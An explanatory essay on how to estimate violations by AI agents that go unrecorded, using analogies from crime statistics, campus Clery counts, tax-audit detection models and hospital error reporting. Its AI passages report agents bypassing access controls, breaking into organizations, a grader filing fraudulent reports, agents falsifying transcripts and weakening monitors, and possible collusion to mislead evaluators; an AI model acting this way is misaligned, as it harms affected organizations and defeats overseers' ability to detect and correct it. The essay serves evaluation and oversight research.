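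In another of the four cases, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The automated grader was inconsistent, marking some of the responses correct and others incorrect. Such misses lower the count of violations, and they can also affect training when the grader's scores feed back into it. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer quoted by Forlini, argues that cheating that a scoring program fails to notice still earns a reward and so becomes more likely next time. In the October 6 case, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

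A company can also know about a violation long before the public does. Fortune (2026) writes that OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had targeted a wiki until Reuters had reported the incident. Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and reported it in research publications. Until the Reuters report, anyone relying on public reports would have missed an incident that OpenAI staff had already detected.

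### Why the latest months look cleanest

When discovery takes months, the trend in a violation count depends on which date the evaluator uses. Suppose agents start committing violations in May and commit 20 every month. The company finds 10% of them in the month they happen and has found 25% by the end of the next month, then 50%, 75%, 90% and finally all of them. At the end of October, its records look like this:

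| Month | Violations that happened | Found so far, by month of event | Found, by month of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| June | 20 | 18 | 5 |
| July | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| August | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| September | 20 | 5 | 18 |
| October | 20 | 2 | 20 |

The agents' behavior never changed, but violations seem to have fallen by 90% when sorted by the date they happened and to have risen tenfold when sorted by the date they were found.

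An evaluator can correct the count by event if she knows how long discovery usually takes. Dividing October's two violations by the 10% that the company normally finds in the first month gives the true figure of 20. But this correction is very uncertain for recent months. If the company had found no October violations, the correction would give zero, even though up to 28 could be hidden at a detection rate of 10%. The delays also have to be estimated from past cases, which leave out violations that nobody has found yet and so make discovery look faster than it is.

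OpenAI's 19 cases could reflect a real drop in misbehavior after June or a delay in finding later cases. The company paused some training, cut models off from the live internet during training and tests, and extended its monitoring, which may have reduced misbehavior. But if August cases take as long to find as some June cases did, they would surface only in October or November, too late for most to appear in a mid-October count. The October 6 case was on the page within ten days, which suggests that OpenAI now finds at least some violations sooner. Publishing the dates when each violation occurred, was discovered and was disclosed would help settle the question. If the counts for August and September hardly rise over the following months, the drop was probably real.

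Anthropic's four incidents show the same shift on a smaller scale. Three were discovered in July and one in August, but one had happened in January and the others from April onwards. The record therefore showed no incidents during some of the months when break-ins were happening.

### From single agents to populations

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent. Even the four Opus 4.7 runs that attacked the same company were separate attempts at the same exercise. The problems with Anthropic's searches would affect logs from a population of agents just as much, because a developer can overlook a batch of transcripts or accept a false excuse however many agents there are.

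The Hugging Face attack involved many agents, which makes its violations harder to count. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by July 13, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. An evaluator could count this as one incident or as about 700 violating agents. Anthropic's figures, four incidents in seven runs, have the same ambiguity on a smaller scale.

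A reviewer who reads one transcript at a time may also miss a violation that involves several agents. In the note from May 12, an agent only asked whether anyone had found a missing file. The note looks harmless until the reviewer sees that other agents were reading and answering such notes. Reviewers who search a population's logs should therefore link transcripts in which agents accessed the same files, servers or accounts.

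The transcripts may be unreliable. Many agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and some worked out how to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They detected no agent altering its stored log afterwards, but could not rule it out. Agents have also sometimes weakened the monitoring that records them, and the entries lost that way are not a random sample.

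An evaluator can guard against this by keeping records that the agents don't write. OpenAI's security monitoring, for example, exposed the Hugging Face attackers by flagging unusual requests involving login credentials, without reading any agent's account of its own actions.

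## Police records and victim surveys: measuring unrecorded crime

Criminologists have long worked with police records that miss many crimes. They call these unrecorded crimes the dark figure and estimate their number from sources other than the police.

A crime can go missing at three points. The victim may not notice it, as when someone assumes that a stolen phone is lost. A victim who does notice may not tell the police. And the police may receive a report but never record a crime. As a formula:

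recorded crimes = real crimes × share noticed × share of those reported × share of those recorded

If victims notice 90% of 1,000 offences and report half of those, and the police record 80% of the reports, the record contains 360 offences and misses the other 640, which are called the dark figure. Interviews with victims can measure what share of the offences they notice they report, and an audit of police files can measure what share of reports the police record. Neither can measure what share of offences victims notice. That share may be low, as when organizations failed to notice break-ins by Anthropic's models.

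### Asking the victims

A victim survey asks a random sample of people what crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. The Census Bureau conducts the interviews for the main US example, the National Crime Victimization Survey, so the answers don't pass through any police department. Interviewers question everyone aged 12 or over in a sampled household every six months for three and a half years, each time about the previous six months. For each incident, they ask whether the police found out and, if not, why. Statisticians weight the answers to match the whole population.

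*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that there were 6.7 million violent crimes and 13.1 million property crimes in 2024, and that the police learned of 48% of the violent crimes and 30% of the property crimes. The preliminary results for 2025 don't include these shares. In 2024 the survey's designers also tested a new questionnaire on a random half of the sample, and the last column of the table compares its count with the old questionnaire's.

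| Crime | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 | Crimes found by the new questionnaire, relative to the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% | +42% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% | −2% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% | −3% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 43% | 41% | +16% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% | +30% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% | +31% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% | +62% |

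Police records therefore give a distorted picture of which crimes are common. They include most car thefts but a much smaller share of other thefts. Levitt (1998), in *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police*, attributes the high reporting rate for car theft to insurance requirements. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisal, doubt that the police would help, or consider the matter private or trivial. These reasons vary by crime, so the data are missing not at random, and a single correction factor for all crimes would be wrong.

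Estimates of the share of crimes reported are rough for rarer crimes. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of robberies reported rose from 42% to 73%, while the share of sexual assaults reported fell from 46% to 24%. Both changes are statistically significant, but victims' reporting habits probably didn't change that much in a year. The 2024 shares come from the half of the sample that answered the old questionnaire, and each respondent represents thousands of people, so a few interviews can change the estimate for a rare crime a lot.

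### The survey's own detection rate

The 2024 survey assigned households to the old or new questionnaire at random, so differences between the two halves come from the questions or from sampling error. The new questionnaire found 23% more violent crime than the old one. It also found 18.4 million property crimes, compared with 13.1 million, but its total includes 1.4 million acts of vandalism, which the old questionnaire left out. Without vandalism, the increase is 30%.

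If the new questionnaire is accurate, the old one detected about 81% of violent crimes and 62% of sexual assaults. But the new one could be too sensitive, since nobody checks the answers against other evidence.

In *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out -- Sort Of* (2026), the crime analyst Jeff Asher noted that the gap between the questionnaires was generally larger for crimes that often go unreported. This holds for violence, where the count of sexual assaults rose most and the counts of robberies and aggravated assaults hardly changed, but motor vehicle theft is a clear exception.

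Where the pattern holds, the police and the old survey tended to miss the same crimes. Capture–recapture estimates are too low for the same reason when two reviewers both find the easy violations. These shared misses also make reporting look more common than it is. The old questionnaire implies that the police heard about some 132,000 sexual assaults in 2024. If the police had heard about none of the extra cases found by the new questionnaire, the share reported would be about 15% instead of 24%.

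### Tracing reports to records

A survey can show that a victim called the police, but not what the police did next. In 2014 Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, checked this in all 43 territorial police forces.

Police in England and Wales log incidents that the public reports. They must open a separate crime record when the reported events probably amount to a crime and no credible evidence contradicts the report. Some forces also take crime reports directly, without logging an incident first.

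For HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014), inspectors first visited every force to find out how reports came in. They then drew samples from a year of incident logs and directly recorded crimes, decided which reports should have led to a crime record, and checked whether one existed. The samples contained 6,880 reported crimes. The police had failed to record 19% of them, which comes to more than 800,000 crimes a year across all forces. The unrecorded share was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence.

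The audit could detect unrecorded crimes because it started from the reports of crime. HMIC also checked the crimes that the police had recorded and found that 96% were classified correctly. An auditor who read only those records would have seen that figure and concluded that the system worked well.

The police can also cancel a crime after recording it, by deciding that it never happened. The rules allow this only if verifiable information shows that there was no crime. HMIC reviewed 3,246 cancellations and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200 for rape. Wrongful cancellation leaves fewer crimes out of the statistics than failure to record does. Police cancelled 7.3% of recorded rapes, and about a fifth of those decisions were wrong, so wrongful cancellation removed roughly 1.5% of recorded rapes.

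The 19% is probably a minimum. HMIC could audit only reports that a force had some record of, so the figure leaves out crimes that an officer heard about in the street and never wrote down. The inspectors also concentrated on the types of incident where they expected to find crimes, and they warn that other types, such as reports of antisocial behaviour, may contain more unrecorded crimes.

Losses in reporting and recording compound. If victims reported 48% of violent crimes, as in the US survey, and the police recorded 67% of those reports, as in the English audit, only 32% would be recorded. The two rates come from different countries and years, so this is only an illustration. In the US, however, Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, found that the FBI's rate of serious nonfatal violence was close to the rate that victims said had reached the police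 in most years from 2000 to 2019. Perhaps US police recorded nearly all the violence they heard about. But police records also include victims whom the survey doesn't cover, such as young children, and these could make up for reports that the police never recorded.

HMIC blamed the failures mainly on weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. It looked for deliberate manipulation and found little firm evidence, though several forces admitted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their records in the past. Police-recorded crime figures had already lost their official standing in January 2014. The UK Statistics Authority ruled that they no longer met its standards after a London police officer alleged that colleagues manipulated them, according to The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog*.

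Recording can improve quickly once someone measures it. In 2013 HMIC found that Kent's police had failed to record about one crime in ten and that more than a quarter of the cancellations it reviewed were wrong. In a follow-up report published in January 2014, HMIC found that recording and cancellation decisions were both substantially more accurate, and concluded that the public could have confidence in Kent's figures.

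An evaluator of AI agents can copy this audit by drawing a random sample of raw material, such as monitor flags, user complaints and staff messages, deciding which items describe a breach of the rules, and checking whether each breach appears in the official count. This measures the last factor in the formula from the first section, the chance that a detected violation enters the record.

### When crime falls and the record rises

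When recording improves, recorded crime can rise even as actual crime falls. Suppose actual offences fall by 10% in a year, from 1,000 to 900, while the share recorded rises from 40% to 50%. Recorded offences then rise by 12.5%, from 400 to 450. In this example, recorded crime rises whenever the new share is above 400/900, or about 44.4%.

A second source can reveal the real trend even if it also misses many crimes, as long as it detects the same share each year. If offences fall from 1,000 to 900 and a survey records 80% of them in both years, it counts 800 and then 720, which is also a fall of 10%.

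That rate changed when the US survey introduced a new questionnaire. According to Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, the old and new questionnaires' results aren't comparable. The new questionnaire alone shows a fall of about 20% in property crime. Comparing the old questionnaire's 13.1 million property crimes in 2024 with the new one's 13.7 million in 2025, leaving out vandalism, would instead show a rise of about 4%.

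The comparison is possible because the old and new versions of the survey overlapped in 2024. An evaluator who replaces a monitor should likewise run the old and new versions together for a while. Her comparison can be more precise than the survey's because both monitors can read the same transcripts.

Hiring more police, like better recording, can increase recorded crime. Extra officers may prevent crime, but they may also make victims more willing to report it and give the police more time to record it. Levitt looked for this effect in three sets of US data. In surveys of 26 cities from the early 1970s, victims generally reported a slightly larger share of crimes where there were more officers per resident. The estimated effect was largest for household theft, where 10% more officers would raise the share reported from 26.0% to 26.4%. National surveys from 1973 to 1991 gave a similar but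 uncertain result.

For the third test, Levitt used murder as a benchmark, because the police find out about nearly every murder. If more officers reduce murder and robbery in the same proportion but also lead to more reports of robbery, recorded robberies should rise relative to recorded murders. In 59 large cities, five of the six crimes tested rose relative to murder as police forces grew. The exception was motor vehicle theft, which victims already reported.

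Levitt averaged the estimates and concluded that each additional officer leads victims to report about five serious crimes that they would otherwise not have reported. If a city hires 100 officers and its recorded crime stays level, the officers may have prevented 500 crimes that victims would have reported, with 500 new reports of other crimes making up the difference. But many of the individual estimates could be due to chance, and Levitt considered the effect too small to explain why earlier studies so often failed to find that police reduce crime.

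Vollaard and Hamed (2012), in *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, found a larger bias. They estimated the effect of police numbers in 21 areas of England and Wales from 2001 to 2008, once with police records and once with a victim survey. The two sources gave similar results for property crime but different ones for violence. They conclude that more police reduce crime but also increase the share of crime that gets recorded, especially for violence. This may be because the police left violence unrecorded more often than other crime, as HMIC's audit found, so extra officers had more room to improve its recording.

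The example of 400 and 450 requires the recorded share of crimes to grow by a quarter, and these studies help to judge how realistic that is. At the average estimate from Levitt's murder comparison, a city would need about three and a half times as many officers to produce that growth. Better recording could produce it much more easily. A force that went from recording 67% of reported violence to 84% would get the same increase without any change in what victims do.

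Two sources can also disagree by chance. In the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), violent crime is down 9.3% from 2024, while the survey's rate of serious nonfatal violence fell by 25%. The two figures are compatible, because the survey's margin of error allows for a fall of about 5% to 40%. Taken at face value, they imply that the police recorded a share about a fifth larger than the year before, but it is safer to conclude only that violence fell.

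### Who the survey misses

Victim surveys leave out some of the people most exposed to crime. The US survey excludes children under 12, prisoners, hospital patients and residents of military bases, and it misses people without an address because it samples addresses. In 2024, 60% of eligible households took part, and 81% of eligible people in those households answered. In 2025 the rates fell to 53% and 78%, so only about four in ten eligible people gave an interview.

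Weighting corrects for this if the people who refuse have experienced about as much crime as similar people who answer. It fails if victims are more likely to refuse, for example because they live with their attacker. The survey also lost two months of interviews in 2025, when government funding lapsed. That gap is less worrying because it was unrelated to who had been a victim, although the remaining months may not have been typical.

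Surveys also rely on memory. People forget incidents or misremember when they happened, and someone who suffers the same crime repeatedly may be unable to tell the incidents apart. In that case the interviewer takes details of the latest incident and an estimate of the total, which the statisticians cap at ten. A woman whose partner has assaulted her every week for six months has suffered about 26 assaults, but the statisticians count only ten. The cap keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the national estimate, but it undercounts violence against the people who suffer it most often.

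Some crimes, such as murder, have no victim who can answer a survey. The survey leaves murder out, but death certificates, which health authorities collect separately from the police, are a good second source. Lohr reports that the murder rate fell by 15% from 2023 to 2024 in the FBI's data and by 13.5% in the health data. Nobody involved in an offence like drug possession has a reason to call the police or tell an interviewer, so the recorded number depends heavily on how hard the police look. A sudden crackdown raises the recorded crime rate in the short term as the police process the arrests, according to a commentary from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies.

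### Second sources for a population of agents

A second source helps only if its information doesn't pass through the recorder being tested. The credit ledger in the Claude town qualifies, as do reports from affected parties such as other agents, users and outside organizations. A second model that reads the same transcripts doesn't qualify, because it can't detect anything missing from them.

| Violation | What an independent record can show | What the affected party knows |
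|---|---|---|
| Theft of credits | The transfer | That credits are missing |
| False plea for money | The balance at the time of the plea | Usually nothing |
| Threat in conversation | Usually nothing | What the other agent said |
| Leak of one customer's data to another | Whose data it was | Usually nothing |
| Switching off a monitor | The change, if a separate system logs it | Nothing, unless the evaluator checks |
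| Secret agreement to mislead the evaluator | Payments, if there were any | Nothing |

Ledgers and victim interviews often reveal different violations. Interviews would miss a false plea for money that shows up in the ledger. A threat moves no credits, but its target can describe it in an interview.

An evaluator could easily run a victim survey in a simulated town. She could save each agent's state, ask a copy what others had done to it, and then discard the copy so the interviews wouldn't affect the town. Every agent would take part, and she could ask every day, before events dropped out of an agent's memory. The answers would still need checking. A copy might invent a crime because the question suggests one, or miss the same manipulation as the monitor because both run on the same model. She could stage thefts and threats to measure what share of victims report them, and question agents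 that nobody had harmed to estimate how many false reports to expect.

Levitt's murder benchmark is harder to apply to AI agents. Estimating how much lying goes undetected from a violation that the log always captures, such as a call to a theft tool, requires a stable ratio between the two, which is why Levitt compared each city only with itself over time. In Emergence AI's towns the ratio varied greatly, and the town with no recorded crimes had the most confirmed lies.

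There may be no second source for the last row of the table. When agents agree in private to mislead the evaluator, there is no victim in the town to interview, and the ledger has no record of it unless they pay each other.

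## Universities that reported no rapes, and what changed under audit

The Clery Act of 1990 requires US colleges to count the crimes on their own campuses and publish the totals, so the college doing the counting also looks better when the count is low. The law is named after Jeanne Clery, a 19-year-old student who was raped and murdered at Lehigh University in 1986. It is now called the Jeanne Clery Campus Safety Act (The Cornell Daily Sun, *Cornell 2025 Annual Security Report*, 2025).

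The law requires every college that takes part in federal student aid to publish each year how many rapes, robberies, burglaries and certain other crimes were reported to campus police or college officials. The figures cover only crimes on or near the campus, so they normally exclude a rape in a student's apartment across town.

### Nine campuses in ten

The American Association of University Women (AAUW), an advocacy group, found that 91% of 11,000 US campuses had reported no rapes for 2014 (Women in Academia Report, *AAUW Analysis Finds College Women May Not Be Comfortable Reporting Rapes*, 2015). The share for 2015 was 89% (Women in Academia Report, *In 2015, 89 Percent of All Colleges and Universities Reported Zero Incidents*, 2017).

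Most of these zeros are unsurprising. Colleges reported 4,431 on-campus rapes for 2014, according to NCES, the federal agency for education statistics. That is about 0.4 per campus, and if the reports had fallen on campuses at random, 67% of campuses would have had none. The reports were also concentrated in public and nonprofit four-year colleges, which accounted for 96% of them. All the public two-year colleges together reported 132.

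An AAUW spokesperson told The Durango Herald that some colleges had probably filed late, and that the analysis had treated their missing data as zeros.

Even among the roughly 4,000 main campuses with at least 250 students, AAUW found that 76% reported no rapes for 2014 and 73% for 2015. But this group includes many colleges where nobody lives on campus. According to NCES's *Criminal Incidents at Postsecondary Institutions* (2024), colleges with residence halls reported 9.9 forcible sex offences (rape or fondling) per 10,000 full-time-equivalent students in 2021, while colleges without them reported 0.7. At those rates, a college of 3,000 students would have a 5% chance of a year with no reports if it had residence halls and an 81% chance if it didn't.

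Karns (2017) made a fairer comparison in *2014 Reporting of Sexual Assault* by including only four-year colleges with student housing. Of these 1,332 colleges, 325 (24.4%) reported no rape, fondling, statutory rape or incest for 2014. Small size could explain many of those zeros too, so each one has to be checked separately.

### Judging a zero against an expected count

The test compares the zero with the number of reports a college of that kind would be expected to record. As with police records, this expected number is the number of offences multiplied by the share that victims report and the share of those reports that the college records.

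If reports arrive independently, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of a zero is e^(−expected reports). Suppose surveys imply 20 offences a year at a college, victims report one in ten, and the college records every report. The expected count is two, and the chance of a zero is e^(−2), or about 14%. Among 1,000 such colleges, about 135 would publish a zero each year without hiding any reports. The chance of five zeros in a row at one college is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

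A realistic reporting rate for rapes on campus is one in ten. *The Value and Validity of Self-Reported Survey Data on the Rape Experiences* (2022) compared nine colleges' Clery figures with a confidential survey of their undergraduates. The survey implied 2,380 completed rapes in the 2014–15 academic year, 770 of them on campus. Victims had reported 60 of the 770, or 8%, to the college or campus police.

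Karns calculated an expected number of assaults for every college. In anonymous national surveys, about 20% of undergraduate women said they had experienced a sexual assault while in college. Karns divided this by four years to get 5% a year, did the same for men and for graduate students, and multiplied the results by enrollment. The total for all 1,332 colleges was 317,852 assaults, against 6,218 reports, which is 2.0%. Applying that percentage to four of the colleges that reported zero gives very different results:

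| College | Students | Expected assaults | Expected reports | Chance of a zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albertus Magnus College | 1,550 | 53 | 1.0 | 36% |
| Alfred University | 2,310 | 68 | 1.3 | 26% |
| Calvin College | 3,993 | 135 | 2.6 | 7% |
| California State University, Dominguez Hills | 14,687 | 505 | 9.9 | 0.005% |

The first two zeros are unremarkable. The last one needs an explanation, though it could be an innocent one. A college where few students live on campus should expect fewer reports than the average residential college, and Karns warns that online students inflate some enrollment figures. Reporting rules also differ. In 2014, Cornell accepted students' reports only within a year of the event, while other universities had no time limit.

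Several years of zeros in a row are more informative than a single year. According to HuffPost, close to half of residential four-year colleges reported no sexual assaults from 2011 to 2013. Colleges received fewer reports in those years than in 2014, but even after accounting for this, a college with 2,000 undergraduates and average reporting would have had only about a 10% chance of three zeros in a row. Unless most of these colleges were very small, reporting or recording must have been far below average at many of them.

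The national trend also suggests that a smaller share of offences used to be reported. Reported forcible sex offences on campus more than tripled between 2011 and 2019, from 3,375 to 11,708, while burglaries fell by more than half. It is much more plausible that more victims came forward, or that colleges recorded more of the reports they received, than that sexual offences tripled.

The Poisson formula understates the chance of a zero if reports come in clusters. At the University of Utah, the number of reported rapes rose from 30 in 2022 to 175 in 2023 and was 146 in 2024. The university's *2024 Crime Statistics Reports Released* (2025) attributes the high figures to one survivor, who reported 110 rapes in a relationship that lasted several months. If a college averages two reports a year but they always arrive in pairs, it averages one pair a year, and its chance of a zero is 37% instead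 of 14%.

An improbable run of zeros shows that at least one factor in the expected count is wrong, but not which one. If victims at the campus with 20 offences a year report one in 50 instead of one in ten, the expected count is 0.4 a year, and five zeros in a row have a 14% chance. The chance is the same if victims report one in ten but only four offences occur each year. The probability of each explanation depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand, as with any empty record.

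The expected number of recorded violations for a population of AI agents can be estimated from an earlier model or from a similar population in the same environment. If the previous model produced about ten recorded violations a week under the same monitor and workload, a week with none means that either the new model is much better or the monitor is faulty, and a monitor fault is quick to check for.

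### Counts that rose during audits

A college can publish a zero because nobody reported a rape or because it left the reports out. In *Concealing Campus Sexual Assault* (2015), Corey Rayburn Yung, a law professor at the University of Kansas, looked for omitted reports using the Department of Education's audits of Clery Act compliance. If a university records more carefully while auditors are there, its count should rise during the audit and fall afterwards.

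Yung limited the study to the 269 universities with at least 10,000 students, because many smaller ones often reported no sexual assaults. The department audited 31 of the 269 between 2001 and 2012. Reported sexual assaults were about 44% higher during the audits than before. Afterwards they fell to a level statistically indistinguishable from the one before the audits, even at universities the department had fined.

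The same universities' figures for aggravated assault, robbery and burglary did not change significantly. PreventConnect's *Clery reporting and prevention* (2015) reports that those crimes rose by closer to 10%, and that sexual assaults recorded by police in the surrounding areas did not rise similarly.

The headline of the University of Kansas press release, *Professor* (2015), misstates the result as universities underreporting by "as much as 44 percent". If the count during an audit is complete, the usual record includes only 100 of every 144 assaults, so it misses 31%.

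Yung suggests several reasons universities might undercount rapes. Staff may exaggerate how often reports are false, and a low public count protects their careers and the university's reputation. Universities also faced little legal risk. There were 31 audits among 269 universities in 12 years, so a university had about a 1% chance of being audited in any one year, and the maximum fine was $35,000 per violation.

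### Could something else have caused the rise?

Audits might have encouraged victims to come forward. Yung considers this unlikely because hardly anyone heard about the audits. Pacific Standard's *University Assault Audits Don’t Tell the Full Story* reports that a search of a news database found only 17 pre-2009 articles about them. But students could have learned of a scandal on their own campus without news coverage. According to *Many universities undercount sexual assaults on campus, research finds* (2015), local complaints about the handling of sexual assaults or other violent crimes triggered most of the audits. The complaint, or the events behind it, could have prompted other victims to report. The later fall in the count doesn't rule this out, since attention to a complaint also fades.

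Complaints can lead to audits, so the audits may also have followed a real increase in rapes. A university might have an unusually bad year, attract a complaint and an audit, and then return to normal by itself. The timing makes this less likely, because such a year should mostly raise the count before the audit. The flat figures from local police are also evidence against it, although they cover different places and partly different people. The best test would use only the universities that the department picked at random, but there were only a few.

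Clery figures also show when an assault was reported but, as Karns notes, not when it happened. If an investigation brings old cases to light, they all count toward the year they are reported. This could have contributed to the jump at Pennsylvania State University, where the reported rate rose 14-fold during the investigation that followed revelations about Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach.

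A jump of that size can also distort an average. If one of 31 universities has a 14-fold rise and the other 30 don't change, the average percentage change is a 42% rise. Yung said that some of the universities showed no rise, but without published figures for each one, readers can't tell whether the 44% is typical or comes largely from a few extreme cases.

The nine-college survey also leaves open whether colleges undercount the rapes reported to them. It estimated that victims had reported 60 rapes, while those colleges' Clery reports for 2014 listed 40. The margin of error puts the estimate between 30 and 90, so the colleges may have recorded every rape they heard about. But increasing 40 by Yung's 44% gives 58, which is closer to the survey's estimate. The nine colleges had also agreed to take part, and colleges with something to hide may have refused.

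In a survey by the Center for Public Integrity, a news organization, 49 of 58 crisis programs and clinics on or near campuses had recorded more sexual offences in one recent year than their colleges had reported in an average year from 2002 to 2006 (Center for Public Integrity's *Campus sexual assault statistics don’t add up*). Some of the difference is legitimate, because clinics also see people assaulted off campus.

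Some of the audited universities probably left out reports that they should have counted. Of these explanations, only this one easily accounts for a rise in reported sexual assaults alone, followed by a complete return to the old level. How many they left out is much less certain, and the other 238 large universities may not have the same gap, since complaints tend to be about universities that handle reports badly. Auditors could measure the gap directly by comparing a random sample of case files with the published count, as the inspectors of English and Welsh police forces did.

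A count of AI incidents can also depend on who is looking. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth break-in while preparing for METR's investigation. An evaluator comparing a company's incident counts over time therefore needs to know how many transcripts its staff reviewed in each period and whether outsiders were checking their work.

### Estimating detection from differences between inspectors

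Yung compared two levels of scrutiny at the same universities. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a more general method, detection-controlled estimation, which uses differences among many inspectors. He applied it to nuclear power plants before setting it out in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990).

The model has two equations. The first gives the probability p that a violation occurs, based on characteristics of the plant or person under inspection. The second gives the probability q that the inspector detects it, based on who the inspector is and how hard the case is. A violation enters the data with probability p × q. A clean record has probability (1 − p) + p(1 − q), where the first term is the probability that no violation occurred and the second is the probability that the inspector missed one. A computer then searches for the values that make the observed records most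 likely.

Suppose two inspectors each examine 100 cases, assigned at random. Inspector A records violations in 30 and inspector B in 15. Random assignment means that both saw about the same number of real violations, so B detects roughly half as many as A. This doesn't reveal how many they both missed:

| A's detection rate, if it is | Cases with a violation | B's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 50% |
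| 75% | 40% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 25% |

Yung's study has the same limitation. If universities recorded every report while under audit, they normally recorded 69% of reports. If they recorded only 80% while under audit, they normally recorded 56%.

In one extreme version of the model in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991), the data determine only the product of the average violation rate and the average detection rate, so frequent violations with poor detection look the same as rare violations with good detection. Other versions can separate the two rates, but only because the analyst has assumed a particular mathematical form for each equation. In effect, the model identifies the best examiners in the data and estimates the other examiners' detection rates relative to theirs. The best examiners' estimated detection rate ranged from about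 75% to over 90%, depending on the version.

In that study, Feinstein applied the method to US tax audits from 1982 and 1985, estimating a separate effect for each of the 43 examiners per year who had handled at least 15 cases. The average examiner detected about half of the evasion. Differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did.

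Feinstein put the tax lost to evasion in 1987 at $83.7 billion, close to the tax agency's own estimate of $84.9 billion. The agency based its estimate largely on a study in which examiners rechecked returns using records that the first examiners had not seen. But when Feinstein analyzed different kinds of evasion separately, the model implied that false deductions were harder to detect than hidden income. Tax officials believe the reverse, because deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein called these estimates "somewhat troubling" and advised caution about absolute detection rates.

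In the earlier nuclear study, *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) analyzed more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The model estimates how often violations occur between inspections and how much inspectors differ in detecting them. It also allows violations to persist from one inspection to the next, so a fault that one inspector missed and the next one found need not be treated as new. Feinstein then examined how the estimated undetected violations related to "abnormal occurrences" at the plants. These events are recorded separately from inspections and provide a check on the estimates, since a plant with many hidden violations should also have more go wrong.

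The method requires that the assignment of cases to inspectors be unrelated to hidden violations, or that the analyst can correct for any relationship. If an agency sends its best inspectors to its worst plants, those inspectors' high violation counts partly reflect the plants. Feinstein's tax model also assumes that examiners never report a violation that didn't happen. Otherwise, an examiner who raises many false alarms looks very good at detecting violations, and everyone else's estimated detection rate falls.

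The first requirement is easy to meet with AI transcripts, which can be assigned to reviewers or monitors at random. The second is much less realistic because monitors raise many false alarms, so a person would have to confirm each flag before it entered the model. Feinstein suggests giving particularly good examiners a set of reference cases to establish the absolute level, and planted violations would serve the same purpose. Like capture–recapture, the method can't estimate a detection rate when no reviewer finds anything.

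### Hospital units that recorded more errors

Detection also depends on whether people are willing to report. In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, joined a study of drug errors in hospitals. She compared the error rates of eight units with how well their staff worked together. She expected better teams to make fewer mistakes, but they had higher recorded error rates. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, concluded that these teams did not make more errors but were more willing to discuss them.

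Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse there who had made a mistake recalled being treated like a naughty two-year-old. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Units within the same hospital differed in this way, so a hospital-wide policy can't explain the contrast.

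Differences in openness can reverse a ranking. If staff in a punitive unit make 20 errors and reveal 25% of them, the record shows five. If staff in an open unit make ten and reveal 80%, it shows eight. A hospital that rewarded the lower count would reward the unit with twice as many errors and give the open unit a reason to reveal less.

With only eight units, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Units with better teamwork might also have had sicker patients who needed more drugs, which would give staff more opportunities for error. Measuring errors per dose would deal with that problem, but it wouldn't separate errors from willingness to report them. That requires a count that doesn't depend on staff reports, such as one made by an observer who watches nurses give drugs and compares each dose with the prescription.

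In chilled exploration, punishment reduces attempts. In the punitive hospital units, it reduced reports of errors but could do little about the errors themselves, because nobody made them on purpose. Either effect lowers the number of recorded violations, so an evaluator who punishes AI agents needs to check whether attempts or reports have fallen. This matters most when the evidence comes from the agents. Anthropic's offline monitor probably flagged its internal research model only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. If developers penalized a model in training for writing about such harm, it might learn to stop mentioning the harm while still causing it.
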